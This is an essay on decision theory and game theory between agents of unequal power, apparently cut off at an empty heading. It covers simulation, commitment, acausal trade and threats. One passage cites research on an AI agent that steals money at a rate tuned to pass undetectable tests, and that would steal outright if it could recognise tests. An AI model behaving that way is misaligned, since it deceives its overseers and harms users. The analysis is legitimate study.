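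The Prisoner's Dilemma with the $1 and $3 payoffs has the same difficulty. Birch would still earn more by defecting, even if it computed Ash's choice in advance or let Ash commit first. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not a generalised trust game, and the theorem about cheap simulation doesn't apply to it.

Well-known puzzles about prediction can give the opposite impression, because they put the predictor in Alice's position. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a stranger stranded in the desert who promises to pay for a lift once they reach town. The driver can tell whether the stranger will keep the promise and gives a lift only to someone who will. Because the driver both takes the risk and makes the prediction, the prediction makes the deal possible. Kovařík and colleagues treat this case and Newcomb's problem as variants of the trust game with simulation. They add that the predictor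 in these puzzles usually follows a fixed rule, so unlike Alice, it is never tempted to save effort by not predicting.

A stronger party's ability to simulate a weaker one can be enough for cooperation when the stronger party prefers cooperating with a cooperator to cheating it. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too. If somebody pays one hunter to simulate the other, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which both hunt the stag, because the simulated hunter can go after it and rely on the simulator to follow. A weaker party in this position needs to know only what the stronger one prefers. But Birch gets its monuments whether or not it plants gardens, so its position is closer to Bobble's.

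These results assume that the simulator always makes the best response to what she learns. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely the results apply. In acausal trade, a stronger party that followed logical decision theory might instead choose a whole policy in advance, such as planting gardens only if its simulation shows Ash carving monuments. With the $1 and $3 payoffs, Ash would get $3 by cooperating with such a party and $1 by defecting, so it would cooperate if it knew about the policy. But Ash learns nothing about Birch's policy from being simulated, so it still has only its own coarse model.

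### When the simulated player can roll dice

Even a simulator with unlimited computing power may be unable to predict a choice that depends on a truly random event. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulation. Pure-strategy simulation, which the 2023 model assumes, reveals the exact action a player will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a player with pure-strategy simulation wins every round, but mixed-strategy simulation gives no advantage.

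This difference undoes the cooperation in the trust game. The follow-up uses a version in which Alice and Bob each earn 20 if she trusts him and he cooperates, he can steal 100 from her, and simulation costs her 2. Bob sends a robot to act for him. Instead of a robot that always cooperates, he could send one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering this rate, *k*, until Alice expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot. This happens when 20*k* = 100(1 − *k*), so *k* is 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

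Bob doesn't have to leave Alice enough to cover the cost of simulating, because she has already spent that money by the time she decides whether to trust the robot. Alice foresees that simulating would cost her 2 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't do it, and without a simulation she walks out.

Theorem 5.1 of the follow-up extends this result to a large class of games. Each is a finite two-player game changed so that the first player moves first and the second player sees her move before choosing a pure strategy. His reply must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other reply would give both players more, but it needn't be his own best response. In these games, enabling mixed-strategy simulation of the second player does not introduce Pareto-improving Nash equilibria. By this, Kovařík and colleagues mean that there is no positive threshold such that, at every positive simulation cost below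 it, some equilibrium gives both players strictly more than any equilibrium of the game without simulation.

The proof generalises Bob's reasoning. Because the second player sees the first player's move, he can plan to answer all her moves except one as harshly as possible. This makes the remaining move relatively attractive without his offering her anything extra. He can then reduce her payoff from that move to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to spend resources on a simulation.

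Simulating a well-informed player can still be useful, because the theorem doesn't rule out equilibria that benefit only one player and doesn't cover pure-strategy simulation. For example, the trust game meets the theorem's conditions, since it makes no strategic difference whether Bob sees Alice's choice before he acts, but pure-strategy simulation benefits both players.

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help if Alice has an option besides full trust and walking out. Suppose she can trust Bob partially by secretly registering her business where taxes are higher and banks are more secure. Partial trust earns each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and limits the theft to 25 if it doesn't. Bob now can't lower his robot's cooperation rate below 75/85 (about 88 per cent) without causing Alice to switch from full to partial trust. At that rate, full trust is worth about 5.9 to her, which is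 more than the simulation costs.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends this robot in 92 per cent of cases and sends one that always defects in the remaining 8 per cent. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. If payoffs are in thousands of dollars, she averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200.

This works only because the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. If it could, Bob could have it steal whenever Alice trusted him partially, and Theorem 5.1 would apply again. A stronger party that can predict the weaker one's move is like a robot that can tell the difference. Suppose Ash could learn the odds that Birch would plant gardens, and Birch could compute how many monuments Ash would carve. Birch could plan to plant nothing unless Ash carved as many monuments as possible, and in that case to plant just enough to leave Ash no better off than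 if it had ignored Birch. Ash would then have no reason to learn Birch's odds. In this case, Birch's foresight prevents a bargain that would have been possible if Birch couldn't see Ash's move.

If Bob draws his password at random in the password example, Alice learns from mixed-strategy simulation only that every password is equally likely, so he can safely join the startup. Kovařík and colleagues combine this with partial trust to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation benefits both players and pure-strategy simulation doesn't. They also show that mixed-strategy simulation can help when two players must choose the same venture before they face the question of trust within it.

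Economists had already studied games of this kind. Kovařík and colleagues credit Felix Várdy with analysing pure-strategy simulation in 2004, when he asked how much a leader's commitment is worth if the follower has to pay to observe it. Other economists have modelled espionage, in which a player buys information about the opponent's choice that is probably, but not certainly, right.

### When the simulated party can tell

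A simulation may also show only one sample of an agent's behavior, with the agent randomizing again when it acts for real. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that manages a user's money and gets a payoff of 1 from investing it or 3 from stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation. If the agent steals in the simulation, it never receives the money and gets 0.

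The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must steal with the same probability *t* in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − *t*, after which its expected payoff is (1 − *t*) + 3*t*. Its overall expected payoff is therefore (1 − *t*)(1 + 2*t*), which is highest at 9/8, when *t* is 1/4. A second undetectable test would stop the stealing, because (1 − *t*)²(1 + 2*t*) is highest when *t* is 0. But an agent that could recognise the tests would invest in every test, steal the real money and get 3.

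Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that, when there are several tests, the agent must also be unable to remember whether it has already taken one. They compare an agent that recognises its tests to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions testing. They also built a set of benchmark problems that includes tests in simulation. Finding the agent's best strategy in such problems is computationally hard in general, and the commercial solver they tried could finish only tiny instances.

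Kovarik and colleagues, in their work on agents that simulate each other, consider two ways a simulated agent might know that it is simulated. If simulations can't be conscious, an agent might be able to tell by checking whether it is conscious, but they argue that this doesn't apply to the AI agents they discuss. They take more seriously the possibility that a sufficiently capable agent might expose the simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment. They still expect undetectable simulation to be possible under some conditions.

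The second objection seems strongest when a weaker party tries to simulate a stronger one. A stronger party can probably produce a convincing result for any experiment a much weaker agent could think of, but a weaker party has little hope of fooling a stronger agent this way. Even if Ash obtained Birch's decision procedure and enough computing power to run it briefly, the simulated Birch might notice that it was in a simulation and behave well because of that.

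The 2023 model also assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate. Suppose instead that Alice always simulates Bobble and the result is right with probability *a*, whatever Bobble has chosen. Bobble then expects 25*a* from cooperating and 150(1 − *a*) from defecting, so it cooperates only if *a* is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The simulation could be wrong because Bobble gave Alice fake source code or changed the code after sharing it. Birch has no code from Ash at all, so it could simulate the wrong version of Ash, and then even a perfect simulation would be no more useful than an inaccurate one.

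## How a simpler party can gain from being predictable

In the commitment game, the player who could simulate her opponent got 1 instead of 2 because he knew she would see his move and adapt to it. A much weaker player can use the same strategy against a stronger one without understanding her in detail.

### The number-writing game

Vladimir Slepnev described the standard example in 2011, and Soares and Fallenstein retell it. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player is a human, and the other follows updateless decision theory and can fully simulate the human.

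The human knows little about how her opponent works, but she remembers hearing that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes and choose the reply that earns it the most, so she writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, because that earns it $1 and any other number would earn it nothing.

The human has made herself the Stackelberg leader, although neither player sees the other's paper. Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 are a Nash equilibrium, so the rules alone give neither player an advantage. Predicting her choice puts the predictor at a disadvantage, because its number depends on hers but hers doesn't depend on what it writes. She can't safely ask for the whole $10, since the predictor would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

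Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can make an agent poorer, and they compare the human's ignorance to an "epistemic high ground". But she isn't completely ignorant, because her plan relies on two general facts about the predictor, that it will foresee her number and that it will then do whatever earns it the most. The rumour she remembers covers only the first, and she would get nothing if the predictor foresaw the 9 and wrote 5 anyway.

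She doesn't have to be very sure that the predictor will give way. Suppose she thinks it gives way to any demand above $5 with the same probability *g*, and otherwise writes 5. Asking for *d* dollars then earns her *dg* dollars on average, while writing 5 earns her $5 in either case. Asking for $9 is therefore better if *g* is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Asking for $6 is better only if *g* is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent, so she needs less confidence to make the larger demand.

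The human in the number-writing game needs to know much less than the weaker party did in Soares's example of the AI system in a box. There, the people with the key had to tell an honest system from a cheat, because nothing would make the system keep its promise once it was out. In the number-writing game, the predictor loses its money if it claims too much, so the human can rely on its self-interest without having to trust it.

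### When an agent can compute its predictor's guess

Gary Drescher reversed the usual inequality in Newcomb's problem to make a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor". His predictor has modest computing power and can't simulate the agent. It forecasts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute. The agent, which follows updateless decision theory, can run the predictor's entire computation. The puzzle then goes like this:

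1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box holds $1,000,000.
2. It now treats the contents of the box as settled, just as it would treat the answer to a sum, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 and 2, which lead to the same choice whatever the prediction is. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
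4. The agent finds that the box is empty, takes both, and gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to carry out step 1 could have taken one box and gotten $1,000,000.

Updateless decision theory was supposed to prevent this kind of loss. An updateless agent uses policy selection: it chooses a whole rule for responding to observations before taking any of them into account. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent gives up nothing by choosing in advance, because it can always choose the rule of reacting to what it sees. But Drescher's agent calculates the prediction instead of observing it, and in the versions of the theory that researchers had written down, an agent sets aside what it observes but not what it calculates.

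The same reasoning can ruin a trade, as it did when Bobble could simulate Alice. If Birch computes Ash's choice and then treats it as settled, Ash needs only a coarse model of Birch to have a good reason to stay out of the bargain.

Slepnev formalized Drescher's puzzle as a problem about two programs that search for proofs. The agent can search through much longer proofs than the predictor can, which lets it find out what the predictor does. The predictor has stronger axioms, which let it prove facts about the agent's reasoning that the agent can't. The predictor finds a short proof that the agent takes both boxes. If the agent instead has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search, the same kind of agent takes one box and the box is full. So the agent's loss comes from combining long searches with weak axioms. Arguably, the losing agent is right to take both boxes, because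 it can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's stronger ones are consistent.

### Choosing a policy before learning too much

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, tries to repair the agent by controlling the order in which it learns things. The agent begins with a short search for proofs of conditional facts, such as that the opaque box is full if the agent takes only that box. If this search finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take one box, the agent takes both. This rule stops anyone from proving the prediction too early, since the agent would then make it false. The agent can then find the conditional proof and act on it before it has done enough computation to simulate the predictor.

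Readers doubted that this would work. One asked whether the predictor wouldn't just predict that the agent takes both boxes. Another objected that an agent that checks every proof up to some length must eventually reach the one that runs the predictor step by step. Nesov replied that the agent would have decided by then. His repair therefore works only if the conditional proof is much shorter than the simulation, which isn't guaranteed in general.

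*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post on decision theory, gives a more general solution. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy for using the results of a much longer run. If the first run is short enough, even a weak predictor can reproduce it and learn which policy the agent chose. At that stage the agent can't yet compute the prediction, so it still regards the prediction as depending on its policy, and it chooses to take one box. Simulating the predictor afterward does no harm, because the agent's policy doesn't use the result.

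The agent may still gain a little by occasionally breaking its side of the deal. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take one box. The agent can then choose a policy of taking one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, but this earns it only about $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box.

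The post also considers an agent whose creator built it to plant flowers but gave it some unrelated goal. The creator read its code and ran it only after concluding that it would plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. Once it is running, it knows that the creator has already decided to run it, and it may see no reason to plant. If it fixes its policy before it can infer that it exists, it plants. But an agent's first sensory data may already tell it that it exists, leaving it no earlier moment to choose.

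The post calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it doesn't say how long the early stage should last. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are still nearly worthless, and if it waits too long, it already knows the fact it needed to ignore. A commenter says that a powerful AI system could hand control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much of what it knows, or miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents if it ignores too little.

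Policy selection also fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up only if the agent crosses as an experiment, a random trial of something it wouldn't otherwise do. According to a proof sketched in the post, the agent eventually concludes that crossing is a bad idea and crosses only as an experiment. A shorter early stage only delays this conclusion.

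For unequal parties, the most important gap is what happens when both agents select policies this way. The post suggests that each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. Two such agents would push each other toward full cooperation, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating slightly less. The post also predicts that the outcome would change dramatically if the agents had early stages of different lengths, but doesn't work out how.

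### Automata against an unlimited player

Game theorists had already studied how a limited player can take advantage of an unlimited one. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) analyses a game that two players repeat indefinitely. The weaker player must choose a finite automaton to play for him, which is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move then determines which state comes next. The opponent can use any strategy.

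Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton of the kind they allow. She can experiment until she has learned enough about the automaton, then play whatever gives her the highest payoff against it. The experiments don't lower her long-run payoff, because it is an average over endless rounds. But the weaker player knows that she will adapt, so he can choose his automaton with her response in mind, and in some games this lets him "blackmail" her.

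A small automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the $1 and $3 payoffs shows how this can work:

| State | Automaton's move | Next state if she cooperates | Next state if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collect** | Defects | Share | Collect |
| **Share** | Cooperates | Collect | Fine |
| **Fine** | Defects | Collect | Fine |

If she always cooperates, she gets $0 in Collect and $3 in Share, an average of $1.50 per round. If she defects whenever the machine cooperates, she gets $4 in Share but then nothing in Fine and Collect, an average of $1.33. If she always defects, she averages $1. Her best strategy is therefore to always cooperate, even though the machine defects in every other round. The machine then averages $3.50. If both always cooperated, each would get $3 per round.

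The advantage disappears in zero-sum games. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can then push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the amount the weaker player could guarantee himself whatever she did. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain the difference using Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if they match and the other if they don't. If she can predict the automaton's next move, she can win the round whatever that move is, so the automaton has no way to reward or punish her. The automaton in the table can do so only because she can earn 4 when it cooperates and no more than 1 when it defects.

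The dominant-strategy result covers only strongly connected automata, which the opponent can move from any state to any other with the right sequence of moves. The automaton in the table is strongly connected, since a player in Fine can always leave it by cooperating. Fortnow and Whang explain that this condition rules out "vengeful" strategies, which may punish a player forever for something she did early in the game. Suppose one machine cooperates forever if the player cooperates on her first move and defects forever if she doesn't, while another does the reverse. No first move is best against both machines, so she has no dominant strategy.

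Fortnow and Whang drop this condition and give the unlimited player a grace period. They require only that her strategy eventually be optimal among all strategies that agree with it in the early rounds. Some computable strategy meets this weaker standard against every finite automaton, but it can take a very long time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine can defect until its opponent plays a password, which is a particular sequence of cooperations and defections. A machine with 21 states can have a password 20 moves long, and for any strategy she might use, there is some password that she won't play in her first million rounds. If the weaker player can use any program that runs in polynomial time (so that its work per move grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds), then against at least one such program, no computable strategy ever becomes even approximately optimal.

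A weaker player who wants to exploit his opponent's adaptation must be simple enough for her to learn, because he can't count on her to play her best response to his machine if she can't find it.

Ash and Birch have no rounds in which to learn about each other. But if Birch can simulate Ash, it can play as many imaginary rounds as it likes and restart Ash after each one, so that Ash never remembers a past defection. Birch can therefore easily learn how Ash behaves. Unlike the automaton, however, Ash can't see a defection and respond to it.

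A demand from Ash matters only if Ash would withhold its monuments from a Birch that planned to ignore the demand. The condition *p*(1 − *s*) > *q* from the bargain with a possible cheat still applies, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that Ash carves for an honest Birch and for a cheating one. If Ash wants nine tenths of what its monuments are worth to Birch, *p* must be more than ten times *q*. In a trade without contact, making the greediest demand therefore takes the most knowledge of the other player, whereas it takes the least in the number-writing game, where the rules punish overclaiming.

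### Refusing unfair demands

A stronger party doesn't have to give way to every demand it foresees. The predictor in the number-writing game could always write 5, whatever the human writes. A human who knew this would also write 5. But refusing outright is harsh on someone who has made an honest mistake about what is fair, since both players lose everything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a softer rule, in which a party facing an unfair demand accepts it just often enough that the demander gets slightly less, on average, than a fair share. If the fair share is 5, the predictor should accept a demand for *d* with a probability just below 5/*d*. It accepts by writing 10 − *d*. If it refuses, it writes 5 and neither player gets anything.

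| Human writes | Predictor accepts with probability just below | Predictor's average, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| 8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | $0.56 |

In every row the human averages slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by asking for more than half. If she honestly believes that $6 is fair, the two players still reach a deal about five times in six.

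The rule can't deter a human who doesn't know about it. She writes 9 because she thinks predictors give way, and the predictor averages $0.56 instead of the $1 it would get by giving way. Suppose that a fraction *k* of humans would ask for 5 if the predictor follows the rule and for 9 if it doesn't, while the rest ask for 9 regardless. The predictor gets about 5*k* + (5/9)(1 − *k*) dollars by following the rule and 1 by always giving way, so the rule is better if *k* is above one tenth. Flat refusal would earn it 5*k*, which is better than giving way only if *k* is above one fifth. So a stronger party can benefit from the softer rule even if most of the weaker parties it meets have never heard of it.

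The weaker party doesn't need to know the rule in detail either. The human will ask for 5 if she believes that a predictor of this kind gives way to a demand for 9 fewer than five times in nine. This is a coarse fact about her opponent, like the rumour about prediction that led her to ask for 9.

Since the predictor can read each human's mind, it could follow the rule only with humans who know about it and give way to everyone else. Whether this makes sense depends on why the others write 9. A logical decision theorist would write 1 when facing a rock with "9" written on it, for the same reason that it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But a human who writes 9 because she has heard that predictors give way differs from the rock, because she might have heard something else if predictors behaved differently. An exception for people who haven't heard of the rule would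 also give people a reason to avoid hearing of it.

Decision theorists disagreed about this when they first discussed such games. Some thought the player writes 9 only because the puzzle stipulates it, so the predictor's loss is no more surprising than losing to a rock. Others replied that the weaker player chooses 9 by reasoning about how the predictor will respond. The second view fits the story better, because the human explicitly bases her number on what she believes about her opponent. It also gives the predictor a reason to refuse, provided she would have believed something different if predictors usually refused.

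### Racing to commit first

If the party that others adapt to gets the better deal, both parties may want to be that party. Two people who each expect the other to give way will both write 9, and neither will get anything. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this contest a commitment race. Each side wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, because a party that knows about the other's commitment can only adapt to it. But a party that commits early has had little time to think, so it may commit to a demand that the other has already committed to refuse. Both can then suffer an outcome that neither would have chosen after more thought.

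Neither Ash nor Birch can see when the other commits, so committing first by the clock gives neither an advantage. Their order in logical time, an idea from Scott Garrabrant, matters instead. Roughly, one decision is earlier than another in logical time if the reasoning behind the later one can use the result of the earlier one. The human in the number-writing game settles on 9 after a minute's thought, and the predictor has to reproduce that thought before it can choose. Her decision is therefore earlier in logical time, even if the predictor wrote down its number before she was born.

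A simple party is usually early in logical time because its reasoning is short. A stronger party can also be early if it chooses its policy using a short piece of reasoning before it simulates anyone, as in policy selection. A weaker party may be able to reproduce that piece, even though it could never follow the rest of the stronger party's reasoning. But each party could keep shortening its reasoning to get ahead of the other, until both had committed themselves while knowing almost nothing.

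Yudkowsky's rule is safer to adopt early than a fixed demand. A party that follows it loses nothing against a partner who asks for a fair share, and two parties who both follow it and agree about fairness get 5 each. The rule doesn't define a fair share, though. An equal split is the obvious answer in the number-writing game because the two players have identical positions, but gardens and monuments have no common unit. If Ash and Birch each calculate a fair exchange honestly and get different answers, each will sometimes refuse a demand that the other thought was reasonable.

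### Using less computing power on purpose

A stronger party might also protect itself by using less of its computing power. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies games between agents that can do this. It treats a one-off game as an endless series of moves that each player fixes at the start. Each player's moves must eventually settle into a cycle, which can be longer if the player has more computing power. In the title, "trade" refers to players never reaching an equilibrium and continually changing their strategies, not to an exchange of goods.

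Li and Deng first assume that every player must use the longest cycle of moves it can manage. Suppose two players of Matching Pennies have cycles of two and three moves. Over six rounds, each move in one cycle meets each move in the other exactly once. Neither player can line up its moves against the other's, so each in effect faces a random mixture of heads and tails. Li and Deng prove that two very powerful players whose cycle lengths are nearly equal but always slightly different can get as close as they like to an equilibrium in any finite two-player game. If the cycles are the same length, either player can line up its moves with the other's and win every round of Matching Pennies, so the players never settle on a pair of strategies.

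The result changes when players may use cycles shorter than their maximum length. In Matching Pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, one of the players can always gain at least a third of a point per round by changing strategy, however unequal the players are. If the player whose cycle is at least as long as the other's wins less than two thirds of the rounds, she can switch to a cycle as long as her opponent's and win every round. Otherwise, her opponent wins at most a third of the rounds, and he can raise this to at least two thirds by reversing all of his moves.

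Li and Deng interpret this as agents pretending to be weaker than they are and so becoming harder to predict, but the proof doesn't really support that interpretation. The player with the longer cycle shortens it to line up with her opponent and exploit him, and she doesn't need to mislead him. Li and Deng prove the result only for Matching Pennies and leave other games open. Matching Pennies is also a poor model of a bargain, because neither player ever wants to be predicted.

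Drescher's puzzle gives a better reason to hold back from simulating the predictor. His agent would have gotten $1,000,000 if it had been unable to run the simulation, so it would also do well to choose not to run it, as long as the predictor could work out that choice in advance. Otherwise the predictor would still expect the agent to run the simulation and would leave the box empty. But the agent doesn't have to give up the simulation to get the money. It loses in Drescher's puzzle because it lets what it learns about the prediction change its choice. If it has already settled on a policy of taking one box, and the predictor can tell, it can run the simulation and still find the box full.

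## Threats against a party that can be read but cannot read back

The human who writes 9 in the number-writing game profits because the predictor can foresee her choice. A party this predictable might also seem easy to extort. Suppose wild gardens already grow on Birch's hills. Birch could resolve to burn them unless Ash carves monuments, even though burning them would be some trouble to Birch. The people of Ash would never see the fire, but they would still lose something they value.

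Unlike an offer to trade, a threat is a promise to do something that would harm both sides, made only to change what the target does.

### The default that separates a threat from a trade

*Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by comparing outcomes. If the extorter does nothing, both parties get the default. If the extorter makes a threat, the victim either surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. It is extortion if four things are true:

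- The extorter likes the victim's surrender best of all the outcomes.
- The victim likes surrendering less than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than backing down or the default would.
- Carrying it out also leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The last condition excludes ordinary hard bargaining. A buyer who threatens to walk away leaves the seller no worse off than before the negotiation, while a victim of extortion would prefer that the extorter had never been able to make a credible threat.

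People who agree on this definition can still disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought a country could by default station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them seems to be a blackmailer, but if he caught them by accident while photographing something else, he may only be charging for a picture he would otherwise have used. *Extortion and trade negotiations* suggests that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default they know.

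Ash and Birch can't negotiate a default, but a natural candidate is what Birch would do with its hills if it had never thought about Ash. Offering to spare the gardens in return for monuments is a trade if Birch would otherwise have cleared them for farmland, and a threat if it would have left them alone. Ash may not know enough about farming on Birch to tell which it is. Birch might also make itself want farmland because it expects monuments in return for holding back, and then even the natural default would be suspect.

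### A blackmailer who acts only when sure of payment

In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, a researcher has a wealthy AI system's source code and can perfectly predict how it will respond to a demand. She has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the system can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She is very averse to risk, so she releases the virus only if she is confident that the system will pay.

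A system that waits until the virus is released and then picks the act with the best effects will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees the payment, so she releases the virus. A system that uses policy selection compares rules instead of single acts. A rule of paying costs it $100 million, while a rule of refusing costs it nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

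If the virus did appear, refusing to pay would cost the system $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the system refuses anyway because it acts as though it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. If it is only part of the prediction, refusing keeps the virus from being released.

The refusing system depends on the researcher to read it correctly. Suppose she is right with probability *a* and releases the virus whenever she predicts payment. On average, a system that always refuses loses 150(1 − *a*) million dollars, and one that always pays loses 100*a* million.

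| Researcher is right | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | $75 million | $50 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 90% | $15 million | $90 million |
| 100% | $0 | $100 million |

When the blackmailer reads the system with more than 60 per cent accuracy, refusing saves more as that accuracy rises. Unequal computing power therefore favours a weaker party that refuses firmly. Such a party doesn't have to read the stronger one. Although treating every partner alike ruins a trade, a weaker party that refuses every threatener alike gives none of them a reason to threaten it.

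### Threats that arrive without a message

The system in this problem sees the virus and can stop it by paying. Ash sees nothing, and carving monuments has no causal effect on Birch's hills. A causal reasoner on Ash would therefore ignore the threat for the same reason it would never trade. Threats at a distance can influence only parties who think their own choices bear on what a distant agent does, the same parties who can trade acausally.

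Evidential reasoners are more exposed. In another problem from Soares and Fallenstein, the system thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who can't influence the scandal, finds out whether it will happen. She then asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and she predicts that the system will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. She explains all this in her message. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. It loses about $100.2 million on average, while a system that refuses loses $0.6 million. A logical reasoner refuses, since its choice doesn't affect whether the scandal happens.

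An evidential reasoner can also make itself vulnerable to a threat by learning of it before choosing a policy. If Ash first learns that Birch has resolved to burn the gardens unless it gets monuments, refusing is evidence that the gardens will burn. If Ash first asks which policy would be the best evidence of a good outcome, refusing looks better, because Birch would have had no reason to make the threat. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, uses "consequentialist" for an agent that considers only the expected consequences of its options, regardless of whether somebody created those options maliciously. Such an agent tends to give in to a threat that is already in place.

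If Ash follows logical decision theory, it can still resolve to refuse after Birch has made its forecast, and Birch will have foreseen this if it reads Ash well. Soares and Fallenstein examine a version where the researcher has the system's original code, and the system can rewrite itself after she obtains the code but before she decides. A causal reasoner won't rewrite itself to refuse. It thinks she is forecasting the old code, whose behaviour it can no longer affect, so becoming firm would only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. A logical reasoner makes the change, because an accurate forecast from the old code will include the decision to change. Ash is always in this position, since nothing it does can causally affect Birch.

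### How far ignorance protects the weaker party

The best-known argument about such threats appeared in 2010 on Less Wrong, a forum where people discuss decision theory. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia entry on the episode, a user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI system would have an incentive to punish people who had imagined it but hadn't helped to create it. Other users broadly rejected the argument. Once such a system existed, punishing anyone for past choices would use resources and wouldn't have made it exist any sooner.

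Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, thought that reply incomplete because it relies on causal reasoning, which is also why he rejects the standard argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2014 he also argued that a blackmailer would most like to be believed without having to carry out its threat. It has a reason to follow through only if the target knows the blackmailer well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody on Earth had that knowledge, or could have made themselves vulnerable to the blackmail even by trying.

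This resembles Soares's point about honest partners and cheats, and similar algebra applies. Let the target's surrender be worth 1 to the threatener, and let carrying out the threat cost the threatener *k*. The target gives in with probability *p* if the threatener would carry out the threat, and with probability *q* if it is bluffing. If the threatener can't be sure how the target will respond, it expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* from a real threat and *q* from a bluff. A real threat is the better policy only if

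*p* − *q* > (1 − *p*)*k*.

If the target can't tell a real threat from a bluff, *p* equals *q*, and a real threat is never better than a bluff. The target's ignorance therefore removes the reason to carry out a threat, just as it prevents a trade.

But it doesn't do so to the same degree. The corresponding condition for a trade was *p* − *q* > *ps*, where *s* is the share that the stronger party gives back. An honest trader has to give something back when the weaker party cooperates, whereas a threatener has to carry out the threat when the weaker party refuses. A threatener therefore rarely has to act against a party that nearly always gives in. With the figures in the virus example, *k* is 1.5. If the target gives in to real threats 90 per cent of the time, a real threat is worthwhile as long as the target gives in to bluffs less than 75 per cent of the time. A trader who gives back half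 would need the corresponding figure to be below 45 per cent. A weaker party that knows a little about the stronger one can thus know too little for a trade but enough for a threat. But if the target gives in to real threats no more than 60 per cent of the time, a real threat isn't worthwhile, however well the target can spot a bluff.

Ash's ignorance also protects only its gardens. If Ash can't tell a threat from a bluff and carves monuments out of fear, Birch gets them without resolving to burn anything, and Ash has worked for nothing. Ash can keep both its gardens and its labour only by refusing to carve.

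Ash might not need to know much about Birch. The human in the number-writing game had only heard a rumour about powerful predictors, and Ash might likewise come to believe that strong civilisations punish those who refuse them. If Ash would not have believed this had they been milder, they have a collective reason to punish. Any one of them could still skip the punishment without changing Ash's belief, unless they all reason so similarly that one can't bluff without the others bluffing too. The objection therefore has some force when the strong civilisations are a type of agent whose members think alike. Ash would still have to guess what that type wants, and another type might punish it for complying. These opposing demands may not balance out, but Ash can follow a policy of refusal without working out which of them is more likely.

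If Ash's scholars later become able to model particular civilisations in detail, they will be better able to trade, but also more exposed to real threats. The most exposed party is one that understands a threatener well and hasn't yet decided to refuse.

### When refusal is unreliable

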